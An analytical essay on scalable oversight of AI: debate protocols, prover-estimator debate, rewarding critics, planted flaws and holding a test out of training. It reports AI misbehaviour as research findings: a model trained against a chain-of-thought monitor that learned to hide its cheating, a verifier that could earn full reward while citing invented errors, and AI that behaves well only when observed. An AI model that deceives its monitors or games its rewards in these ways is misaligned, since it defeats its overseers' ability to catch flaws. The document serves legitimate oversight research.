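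Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the approval rate for wrong answers was 7.3 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while judges rejected right answers about as often. The critic typically gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input that broke the program.

The results for the Opus pairing are different when the judge sees only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Compared with seeing the answer alone, Opus 4.5 accepted 33 percentage points more of the right answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. On its own it had rejected too many answers, and the critic's statement mostly made it more likely to accept them. That is much less useful to an employer whose main fear is a flawed plan.

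Later speeches made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A rebuttal did help Arcadia's judges on programming problems and grid puzzles, so how much it helps probably depends on the models and on what the first critique leaves unsettled. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models, and they leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

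A second proposer defending its own answer was no substitute for the critic. On the programming problems, adding one made no detectable difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

All of this assumes a clear standard of correctness. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges in debates approved 90 per cent of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30 per cent for judges who saw only an answer. They traced the difference to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both end dates, which makes ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote ten and the judge agreed, but their answers failed the test. A plan for a power grid is far more open to such disputes, and there is no test to reveal them afterwards.

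### A flaw that nobody can locate

A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, but other arguments are much harder to attack. Suppose team A claims that the grid will have enough power in every hour of next year and supports this with 8,760 calculations, one for each hour. One calculation is wrong. Team B has studied thousands of grids and is confident that this design will run short at some point, but it can't say when. If the judge has time to check ten calculations at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 1 in 876. Team B can tell the judge that one of the calculations is wrong, but a bluffing critic would say the same about a good plan.

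This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, credit it to a 2020 report by Beth Barnes and say it arose naturally in earlier experiments. Reading team A's thoughts would not solve it, because team A may not know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent challenges an interval, the debater divides it again and repeats the claim. To win, the opponent must keep choosing an interval that contains a factor, which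 amounts to factoring the number. Both debaters know from the test that one of the assertions is false, but neither can tell which one.

### Making doubt count against the proposer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The proposer, now called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The critic, now called the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the debate reaches a claim that a human can judge directly.

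At that last step, the prover earns

s(o − p),

where p is the estimator's probability and o is 1 if the human judges the claim true and 0 if not. The value of s is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds the prover can earn rewards by spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities, and it gets an initial reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with its answer.

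A simplified case with one round shows why hiding a flaw no longer benefits the prover. Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says its probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. A prover who knows that all ten claims are true gains 0.1 every time. The estimator has to be accurate about its own uncertainty, which is much easier than finding the false claim.

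But a gain of 0.1 is small, and a dishonest estimator could use the same vague doubts against a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, so that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs ten claims all to be true has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that an argument concludes a drug works because most studies favour it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, which gives ρ = 4.

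If the prover breaks its claim down through d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The estimator's remaining error has to be small compared with this payoff, or the payoff won't separate honest provers from dishonest ones. Judging fragile arguments therefore quickly becomes resource-intensive.

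The theorem also requires that the problem break down into claims that the human judges correctly, and that an honest prover know the answer to every claim it raises. Being unstable or full of unanswerable claims doesn't protect a false argument, because the estimator can still keep the prover's payoff low. But this holds on average over many questions, so it gives less assurance to an employer with one irreversible decision. The computation the estimator needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

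The work is theoretical, and an earlier version had an error in the main theorem that came from its definition of stability. Three co-authors who joined later found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

With this protection, an employer loses some good plans. The protocol rejects a sound argument if the prover can find only unstable ways to break it down, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. A grid design that stays safe only if forty things all go right would probably be rejected, even if all forty would in fact go right. A design with several independent backups would have a better chance of being accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about code review, in which a reviewer who can't find a bug can still say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

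### As the debaters pull ahead of the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to estimate how well oversight works when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers and a judge chose between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a malicious change in a program and another looked for it. Mafia was the party game in which villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Wargames, a model played an AI trying to escape from the company that built it.

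They measured skill in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then fitted lines to show how skill at each game changed with general ability.

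For an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The rates fall further against stronger opponents. Debate's rate is much higher largely because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, listening to the debate raises the judge's estimated accuracy less than two percentage points above chance.

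These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all five succeed only 77 per cent of the time.

Results were more encouraging on a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, where models with more general ability were better judges but no better at beating judges as debaters. An employer might therefore gain more from a better judge than it loses from cleverer debaters. On another set of questions, though, neither judges nor debaters improved much. Engels and colleagues also used prompts to give the models their roles, so the results may be weak evidence about a system that has trained for a long time to win.

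Engels and colleagues varied the gap between the debaters and the judge, and Elasky and colleagues used one model as both proposer and critic. Neither group tested a critic stronger than the proposer, which is what Christiano asked for.

### Experts who try to agree

If a weak judge learns little from watching two experts argue, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, a method based on human mediation, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then read the exchange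 and chose an answer.

Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2 per cent after debate. Choosing at random between the two experts' answers would have scored 50 per cent, so on average the debates did not help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and questions, but its lead was 21.3 percentage points with one pair of experts and only 4.3 with the other.

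The stronger expert in each pair was right 64.6 per cent of the time on average before any discussion. An employer who knew which expert was stronger would have done slightly better by always believing it. The judge contributed very little once disagreements were resolved. When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time, whether or not it was right.

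The benefit disappeared for stronger judges. With one pair of experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Judges who can follow an argument seem to gain from hearing both sides.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts follow instructions and reason honestly, and they say that both methods are vulnerable if an expert doesn't. It is hard to assume this of Christiano's teams, because they care only about their reward. If team A gains from getting its plan accepted, it has little reason to concede a point just because it is true.

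### Keeping plans within reach of explanation

Christiano also suggests changing which plans the judge has to assess and who writes them. The employer can restrict team A to the kinds of plans the judge understands well. For the grid, this might mean fixed rules for switching power lines, with an engineer approving anything the rules don't cover. Team A then has a shorter case to make and fewer places to hide a flaw. Stability also suggests refusing any plan whose safety depends on every step in a long chain going right. Both restrictions would exclude a control system that learned its own methods and worked better than any rules an engineer could write.

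A more ambitious approach is to ask for plans that are designed to be easier to verify. Christiano wants team A to look for ideas that are "demonstrably bad if they are bad at all." In a simple case described by Zhang and colleagues, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements for speakers and rooms against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, a random check catches a clash with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the AI is.

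The form of the plan makes a large difference to such checks. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the judge has time to check 50 of them. The judge has a 25 per cent chance of catching a flaw that breaks one requirement, but about a 95 per cent chance of catching a flaw that breaks ten. An employer should therefore ask for plans in which any serious flaw would show up in many places, unlike an argument that can fail at a single step.

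Checking more pieces makes the judge more likely to reject a good plan by mistake. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues analyse, one failed check rejects the claim, so a judge who wrongly fails 2 per cent of sound pieces would let a good plan through 50 checks only 36 per cent of the time. Their guarantees also require someone to know how likely each check is to pass a false claim. That is possible for a schedule, and perhaps for the claim that no single line failure will overload the rest of the grid, which engineers can simulate line by line, but it is much harder for the claim that the AI will still behave well once nobody is grading it.

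Christiano's last measure of this kind is throttling, which means hiring advisers who are no smarter than the job requires. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight gets worse as the gap between overseer and adviser widens, which supports throttling. Throttling both teams would give up the much stronger critic that Christiano wanted, but the employer could throttle only team A and keep a strong team B to look for flaws in team A's simpler plans.

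It is hard to know how much ability the job requires before anyone has produced a good plan. The employer could begin with a weak team A and replace it with a slightly stronger one each time team B defeats its plan. But the first plan to survive might come from the first team A that is good enough to fool the judge.

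## Paying the critic: burden of proof, ties and penalties for empty objections

The critic (team B) is rewarded only when the judge rejects a plan, so it has a reason to object even to good ones. It will also rarely run out of objections, since almost any plan can be improved. A critic much smarter than team A could show that the design for the city's grid includes slightly too much battery storage, or that a different training schedule would save a month. Both objections may be true, but neither is a good reason to reject the design.

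In his post on Arbital, Christiano warns that team B may do worse than nitpick. It may claim that a problem is serious but too subtle to explain easily, make desperate emotional appeals, or try to scare or threaten the person who would carry out the plan. Team B might say, for example, that the grid design will one day black out the hospitals for reasons the judge could never follow, but a bluffing critic could say the same about a perfect design.

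He doesn't think this is a big problem. He suggests letting team A answer, requiring team B to find significant flaws, and allowing the judge to declare a tie.

### Rebuttals and serious flaws

A rebuttal works well against small complaints because team A can fix them. If the design includes too much storage, for example, team A can buy less. But even good rebuttals don't end the argument, since a smarter critic can find another small improvement after every fix. Experiments by Arcadia and by Elasky and colleagues gave different results on how much rebuttals improve the judge's verdict.

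The employer therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Christiano's rule puts the burden of proof on team B. At some point the employer should accept the plan unless team B finds a serious problem, even if team B can still improve on it.

He doesn't say how serious a problem has to be. One reasonable standard is whether the flaw makes the plan worse than what the employer would do without it. Suppose the grid design would save the city $100 million a year compared with human operators. A critic could meet the standard by showing that the design adds a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $4 billion blackout, because the expected loss of $200 million a year exceeds the saving. Showing that cheaper storage would save another $3 million wouldn't be enough.

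Under this rule, team B has a reason to exaggerate, and the argument moves from whether a flaw exists to how much it matters. Even a critic with no stake in rejection can misjudge how much a flaw matters. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, asked AI models to judge 888 proofs written by other models and already marked by mathematicians. The mathematicians separated fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Despite this strictness, it also accepted 112 invalid proofs.

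An employer can make exaggeration harder by requiring team B to state what would fail and how much damage it would do. The judge can check a claim that two substations will overload on a hot evening, but not a general claim that the design is dangerous.

### What a tie changes

When an objection leaves the judge worried but unconvinced, Christiano suggests a tie, in which the employer doesn't use the plan but team B gets no reward.

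If the judge cannot declare a tie, team B can earn the same reward by frightening the judge as by proving a flaw. Allowing ties means that team B is rewarded only for proving a flaw. A critic that can prove a flaw will therefore present it, and a critic with a flaw that is hard to explain has a reason to work on the explanation. Ties also make the judge's task easier, because the judge only has to decide whether team B has shown that the hospitals will lose power. Deciding whether they really will may be impossible.

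The tie does less to restrain a critic that has no flaw to prove. Such a critic gets no reward whether it stays silent or scares the judge, so the reward doesn't discourage it from scaring the judge about every plan.

The effect on good plans depends on which plans team B raises the alarm about. In the earlier illustration with 100 plans, 20 good plans and 20 with unexplainable flaws survived team B's criticism. If the judge declares a tie whenever team B sounds alarming enough, and this happens to half of the good plans and half of the flawed ones, 10 of each remain. The employer has lost half its good plans, and a surviving plan is no more likely to be good than before.

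If the alarms instead stop 15 of the flawed plans and 5 of the good ones, 15 good plans and 5 flawed ones remain, so three quarters of the remaining plans are good. The tie is useful here because team B raises the alarm more often when it has found a flaw. To give team B a reason to do so, the employer has to penalize it for false alarms.

The harm a tie does also depends on what happens next. A city that declares a tie on the grid design keeps its human operators and can ask for another design next month, but a tie does much more harm if the old system is already failing.

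### How large the penalty should be

Suppose team B earns W for a flaw it proves, loses c for an objection that the judge finds empty, and gets nothing for silence. If team B thinks that there is a probability p that its objection is right, and the judge always sorts real flaws from empty objections, objecting earns on average

pW − (1 − p)c.

This is positive when

p > c/(W + c),

so team B objects only when its confidence is above that threshold. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and team B objects to everything. With c = W, it objects when it thinks the flaw is more likely real than not. With c = 3W, it has to be more than 75 per cent confident.

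A critic that faces no penalty for empty objections, like a student whose exam doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep making up facts because most tests of them reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

To see what a heavy penalty does, suppose team B reviews 100 plans. It is 90 per cent confident of a serious flaw in 20 of them, 60 per cent confident in 30, and 10 per cent confident in the other 50. If its confidence is accurate, 41 of the plans have a serious flaw.

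| Penalty | Objections | Real flaws raised | Empty objections | Real flaws left unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 100 | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| c = W | 50 | 36 | 14 | 5 |
| c = 3W | 20 | 18 | 2 | 23 |

Raising the penalty from W to 3W prevents 12 empty objections, but it also prevents 18 true warnings, all about plans that team B thought were probably flawed.

The right penalty depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the employer. Let H be the harm from a flaw that team B doesn't mention and F the harm from an empty objection, including the judge's time and any good plan lost. The employer wants to hear an objection when pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(H + F). Team B will use the same threshold if c/W = F/H. The penalty should therefore be smaller, relative to the reward, for more dangerous plans. If an unmentioned flaw in the grid design would do 20 times as much harm as an empty objection,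 the penalty should be a twentieth of the reward, and team B should object whenever it is at least about 5 per cent confident.

OpenAI describes a similar calculation on its alignment blog for an AI system that reviews code changes. It wants the expected benefit of reporting a bug to outweigh the effort of checking the report and the damage from a false alarm. It accepted slightly more missed bugs to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy. A judge who has heard 59 empty objections may likewise stop listening to the next one, so F can be larger than the time and effort of a single hearing.

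The model also assumes that team B can prove every real flaw. Suppose it can prove only half of them, and the judge counts every unproven objection as empty. If c = W, a critic that is certain of a flaw wins W half the time and loses W the other half, so it gains nothing on average by objecting. This is a good reason to keep ties alongside penalties, so that team B loses c only when the judge finds that the objection is wrong.

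But then a vague warning is free again, because the judge can't show that it is wrong. The employer could charge a small fee for each tie. A critic that is certain of a flaw but has only a one-in-five chance of explaining it would still object as long as the fee is below a quarter of W. A pure bluffer, with no chance of proving anything, would lose the fee every time, but so would an honest critic that found a flaw it couldn't explain.

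### Penalising invented errors in proofs

The AI company DeepSeek has trained a critic with a penalty of this kind. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that criticises them. The verifier lists the problems in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors, or 0 if it is fatally flawed.

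Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs on the same scale. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to theirs. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|.

This formula does not depend on the problems that the verifier lists. If a proof contains a fatal error in its third step, the verifier could give the proof a zero, cite a nonexistent error in the seventh step instead, and still earn the full reward.

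Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticism. Mathematicians first graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. It gives an analysis 0 if all the listed errors are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if every listed error is valid, the analysis describes the proof accurately, and its score follows from the errors. The verifier's new reward was the old one multiplied by this grade, so an analysis that gave the right score but listed only invalid errors received no reward.

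After this change, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so part of the gain could come from learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

Kong and colleagues provide a more independent check by comparing two trained verifiers with the verdicts of human experts. One verifier was rewarded only for the right verdict, while the other's reward also depended on its reasons. The first caught 67.3 per cent of invalid proofs and the second 72.1 per cent, and both accepted valid proofs at nearly the same rate. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that checking a verifier's reasons can improve its verdicts too. Models also commonly give wrong reasons for correct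 verdicts. Across the 11 models in the main comparison, the average success rate on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points when a model also had to explain the verdict correctly.

### From proofs to plans

Some of the meta-verifier's work would carry over easily to plans. It checks whether the proof contains the step that the verifier complains about. Similarly, if team B says that nobody will grade the AI after the first year, the judge can look up the grading schedule.

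Checking whether the complaint is valid is harder. A mathematician can usually read two steps of a proof and tell whether one follows from the other. But if team B says that the AI will learn to conceal faults from the engineers, reading the plan won't show whether team B is right. Expert grades for such objections would be partly guesses, and a meta-verifier trained on them would learn to reproduce those guesses.

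DeepSeek's formula would also work differently for team B. DeepSeek's verifier earns the full reward for correctly saying that a proof has no errors, so it loses that reward if it raises a false objection. If we ignore the half marks, it should object when it is more than 50 per cent confident that there is an error, as in the payoff model with c = W. Team B earns nothing for silence. Multiplying its reward by a grade would reduce the reward for invented flaws to zero but never below it, so team B would still object to everything. The employer would have to add a deduction for empty objections, or reward team B for correctly staying silent, which requires knowing that the plan is good.

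The meta-verifier also ignores errors that the verifier misses. It is instructed to treat an analysis that finds no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score-based part of the reward penalises missed errors, and that part requires a correct score for each proof.

Shao and colleagues later produced many of those scores automatically. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported problems, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment. An employer could also have the same critic review a plan many times, but if the critic misses a flaw every time, the employer has no expert to point it out.

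### Planting flaws for the critic to find

A critic that is penalised for false alarms may also stop looking for flaws. Suppose team B loses 1 point for each plan it examines, for example because the employer charges for computing time. A proven flaw earns 10 points, and team B finds 80 per cent of the flaws it looks for. Examining plans then gains points on average only if more than one plan in eight is flawed. If team A improves until only one plan in fifty is flawed, team B scores higher by approving everything unread.

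Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, studied how to pay someone to watch others when watching takes effort and only the watcher knows what he saw. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he will make whichever report earns the bonus without counting the money. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

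In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can be sure of his wage only by counting the money.

In a more formal version, the owner secretly tells a worker to shirk in a share q of cases and asks a monitor to report whether the worker worked. The monitor earns 1/q for correctly reporting a shirker and 1/(1 − q) for correctly reporting a worker. On average, a monitor who always gives the same report without looking earns 1, and a monitor who looks earns 2. The extra 1 covers the effort of looking. If the owner tells the worker to shirk in only one case in a hundred, the reward for catching a shirker has to be 100. Rahman acknowledges that such large payments may be unrealistic.

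Airports do something similar by adding images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a version for AI critics. Contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated critiques of the code, partly on whether they caught a particular bug. Long critiques that cover many points tend to do well on that measure, so the contractors also rated whether each critique contained imaginary bugs or nitpicks.

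In the example where one plan in fifty is flawed, the employer could make it worthwhile for team B to look for flaws by planting some in about 11 per cent of the plans. If catching a planted flaw earned 50 points instead of 10, a little over 2 per cent would be enough. The employer would have to remove the planted flaws before using any of the plans.

Ann expects the till to balance if she took no money from it, but a plan in which the employer planted no flaw may still have one of its own. Paying team B only for silence on such a plan would punish it for finding that flaw. The employer should therefore pay for any flaw that team B proves and use planted flaws only to check whether team B is looking.

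Too many planted flaws could also bias a critic towards finding a flaw in every plan. When Kong and colleagues added training examples that were mostly flawed proofs, their verifier's acceptance rate for valid proofs fell from 66.1 to 56.8 per cent. Adding correct proofs raised it to 81.4 per cent. This remedy is harder to copy for an employer that can't test plans, because it has few plans that it knows to be good.

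The critic also mustn't know where the planted flaws are. Having team A plant them conflicts with Christiano's wish for team B to listen in on team A's thinking. The employer could have someone else insert the flaws after team A submits its plan, but that person must understand the plan well enough to spoil it subtly. Planted flaws are also likely to resemble flaws people already know how to look for. And even a critic that finds every planted flaw might deliberately let through a plan it wants the employer to accept.

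Rahman's scheme is open to collusion too, since the worker could tell the monitor what the owner said. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of monitors who watch one another and care only about their own gain. If neighbours in the chain can strike corrupt deals to avoid punishment, monitoring works only when rewards or punishments can grow without limit. An employer with a fixed budget therefore can't solve the problem by hiring another critic to watch the first.

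### Paying after the plan has been in use

Christiano suggests holding back the reward until a plan has been in use, which would let the employer settle some of the teams' disputes by seeing what happens. Suppose team B warned that the grid design would fail in a heat wave, and the judge accepted the design anyway. The employer can see who was right after the first heat wave and pay both teams accordingly.

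This works only for plans that the employer uses. If team B's warning persuades the judge, the city never builds the design and nobody finds out whether the warning was true. The employer could try a rejected design on a small scale, perhaps in one district with human operators standing by, but a short trial may miss a real flaw.

Let v be the chance that a real flaw shows up during the trial, and suppose that the employer charges team B the penalty c if nothing goes wrong. Team B then objects only if

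pv > c/(W + c).

When c = W, the right-hand side is one half, so team B stays silent about a flaw that has only a 10 per cent chance of showing up, even when it is certain the flaw exists. It would speak up only if the penalty were less than a ninth of the reward. Delayed payment therefore discourages warnings about rare disasters unless the penalty is very small. Delayed payment helps even less against an AI that behaves well only while people are watching.

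### Betting on what the judge would conclude

All of these rewards and penalties take up the judge's time, because the judge has to hear each objection before deciding whether it is real, empty or a tie. Christiano has explored saving some of that time by having the two sides bet on what the judge would conclude after studying the question properly. If either side refuses to bet, the judge can treat the matter as settled without hearing the argument.

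Suppose each team starts with some points, and one point buys one minute of the judge's time. The judge offers team A a ticket that pays 100 points if a full hearing favours the plan, and offers team B a ticket that pays 100 points if it doesn't. Team A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it pays 65 points for its ticket. Team B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, so it pays 55. The judge collects 120 points and pays out 100 whoever wins, which leaves 20 points to cover a 20-minute hearing.

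If the hearing would take two hours, the judge can offer tickets that are six times as large. A team that was bluffing then has more to lose and may back out. If both teams agree that the plan has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the judge has no disagreement to profit from and can use that figure without a hearing. The teams also have a reason to settle disputes between themselves, since the judge keeps the profit from any disagreement they bring.

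The same method works for smaller claims within an argument. Either team can assert something, the other can offer a version it considers more accurate, and they bet on which one the judge would find more helpful. A team that runs out of points can't make more claims. To keep bad luck from silencing a team, Christiano suggests that if there are N similar claims, the stake on each should be at most 1/√N of the total stock of points. With 600 points and 100 claims, that allows 60 points per claim. The stakes could then add up to 6,000 points, or 6,000 minutes of hearings, though the judge has set aside only 600 minutes.

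Christiano leaves open how the judge would estimate the length of a hearing in advance. The bets also concern only what the judge would come to believe. If a flaw in the grid design is so hard to explain that the judge would miss it even after a full hearing, team B would lose its points by betting on it, and the judge would accept the design without hearing the objection.

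## A third team that attacks the plans the critic has passed

No matter how the employer pays team B, team A can still learn to hide flaws from it. In Christiano's late-attack design, team C, which is better equipped, attacks the plans that team B has passed, and team A keeps its reward whatever team C finds.

In his Arbital post, Christiano hopes that a third team could combine the advantages of the plausibility and survival rewards. The late-attack design keeps the survival reward, so team A still has a reason to fix flaws, and it adds a reviewer that team A has no reason to study.

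### From submission to final verdict

Suppose team A disguises the gap in the grid design by spreading the end of grading across a long schedule. Team B can't get the judge to see the problem, so the judge accepts the design and the employer pays team A.

Team C sees the design only at this point. It has a month and a simulator, which it uses to run the schedule and show the judge that nobody is grading anything by the thirtieth month. The judge rejects the design, and team A keeps its pay.

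The employer pays team A in full even for a plan it throws away, because taking the money back would give team A a reason to learn what team C looks for. With AI systems, the equivalent is to calculate team A's reward from the judge's verdict on team B's attack and to keep team C's verdict out of training altogether.

In the earlier illustration with 100 plausible plans, if team A repairs half of the flaws that team B can explain and disguises the rest, all 100 plans survive team B and 50 of them are good. Suppose team C then persuades the judge to reject 80 per cent of the flawed plans and 10 per cent of the good ones. That leaves 45 good plans and 10 flawed ones, so 82 per cent of the remaining plans are good. If team A prepares for team C as well, and the judge rejects only 20 per cent of the flawed plans, 45 good plans and 40 flawed ones remain. The good share is then 53 per cent, slightly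 above the 50 per cent without team C.

To catch 80 per cent of the flawed plans, team C has to be good at explaining flaws as well as finding them. Of the 50 flawed plans, 30 have flaws that team A disguised, and 20 have flaws that team B could never have explained to the judge. Even if team C exposes all 30 disguised flaws, it must still explain 10 of the other 20 to the judge. It might be able to do this with a simulation when a long argument has failed. If team C could explain none of the 20, the good share would be 69 per cent.

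Preparing for team C could also do some good, because team A might repair flaws instead of hiding them. In the illustration, preparation gets 30 more plans past team C. If team A had repaired more than 82 per cent of those 30, a smaller share of the employer's plans would be flawed than if team A had ignored team C.

### What to pay team C for

Christiano doesn't say how to reward team C. The simplest answer is to reward it on the same terms as team B, and to plant flaws for it to find if real ones become rare.

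The deduction for an empty objection should be smaller for team C than for team B, because nobody reviews a plan after team C. If an unmentioned flaw again does 20 times as much harm as an empty objection, the earlier threshold of about 5 per cent confidence suits team C. But team C may still catch a flaw that team B misses. If it catches 80 per cent of those flaws, team B's silence about a flaw does only 4 times as much harm as an empty objection, so team B could wait until it is 20 per cent confident before objecting. The employer should be careful about raising team B's threshold, though, because team A repairs flaws only to get its plans past team B.

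Penalizing team B whenever team C finds a flaw that team B missed would make team B search harder, but it would also encourage team B to imitate team C. Team A would then have to get its plans past an imitation of team C to be rewarded, so it would end up preparing for team C after all.

### A test kept out of training

Machine-learning developers take the same precaution when they fit a model to one part of their data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another part, the holdout set. A model can score well on the training set by memorising it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the holdout score is a valid estimate of the model's true accuracy because the model is independent of the holdout data. In the late-attack design, team B is like the training set and team C is like the holdout set.

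*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post, recommends a similar division for AI systems, with some measures of good behaviour used in training and others kept for evaluation. Its reason is that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it played no part in training. The post cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, for signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

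MacDermott (2025) gives a numerical example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. A developer has many ideas for training an AI, but only 10 per cent of them produce an aligned AI, roughly one that tries to do what people intend. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned AIs pass and 90 per cent of misaligned AIs fail. A small change to a misaligned AI that fails the test would let it pass.

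If the developer penalises the AI during training for failing the test, training will probably make that small change. Nearly every AI would then pass, and about 10 per cent of them would be aligned, as before. MacDermott admits this is a guess about how training would go.

The developer could instead train without using the test, discard any AI that fails it and start again with another idea. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the AIs that pass would therefore be aligned.

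In general,

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | good)/P(pass | flawed).

In MacDermott's example, the ratio on the right is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. For team C, the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, when team A ignores team C, and 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, when team A prepares.

A test can fail if the people being tested know it in advance, as another of MacDermott's examples shows. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can translate it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and his location, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

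In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested repeated drawing on tasks such as mathematics and Sudoku. One model produced up to ten answers, stopping when another model, the verifier, accepted one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right would equal the share of the verifier's acceptances that are right, which is 50 per cent in MacDermott's example. Across 144 pairs of models, the improvement predicted by this formula was closer to the actual improvement with ten attempts than with three.

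### Objections to drawing again

A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that the ideas on the developer's list may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does, and that the test errs independently on each attempt. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so the chance of alignment after a pass is still 10 per cent.

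The number of failures before the first pass is, however, evidence about whether the AI that passed is aligned. If the first AI passes, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is aligned. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 10 per cent, and on the third it is about 1 per cent. An employer should therefore count team C's rejections and worry if ten plans from copies of the same model fail before one passes.

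MacDermott agreed that drawing again helps only when some ideas work and others don't. But he doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment turned out to be easy, so he thought the test would still be useful.

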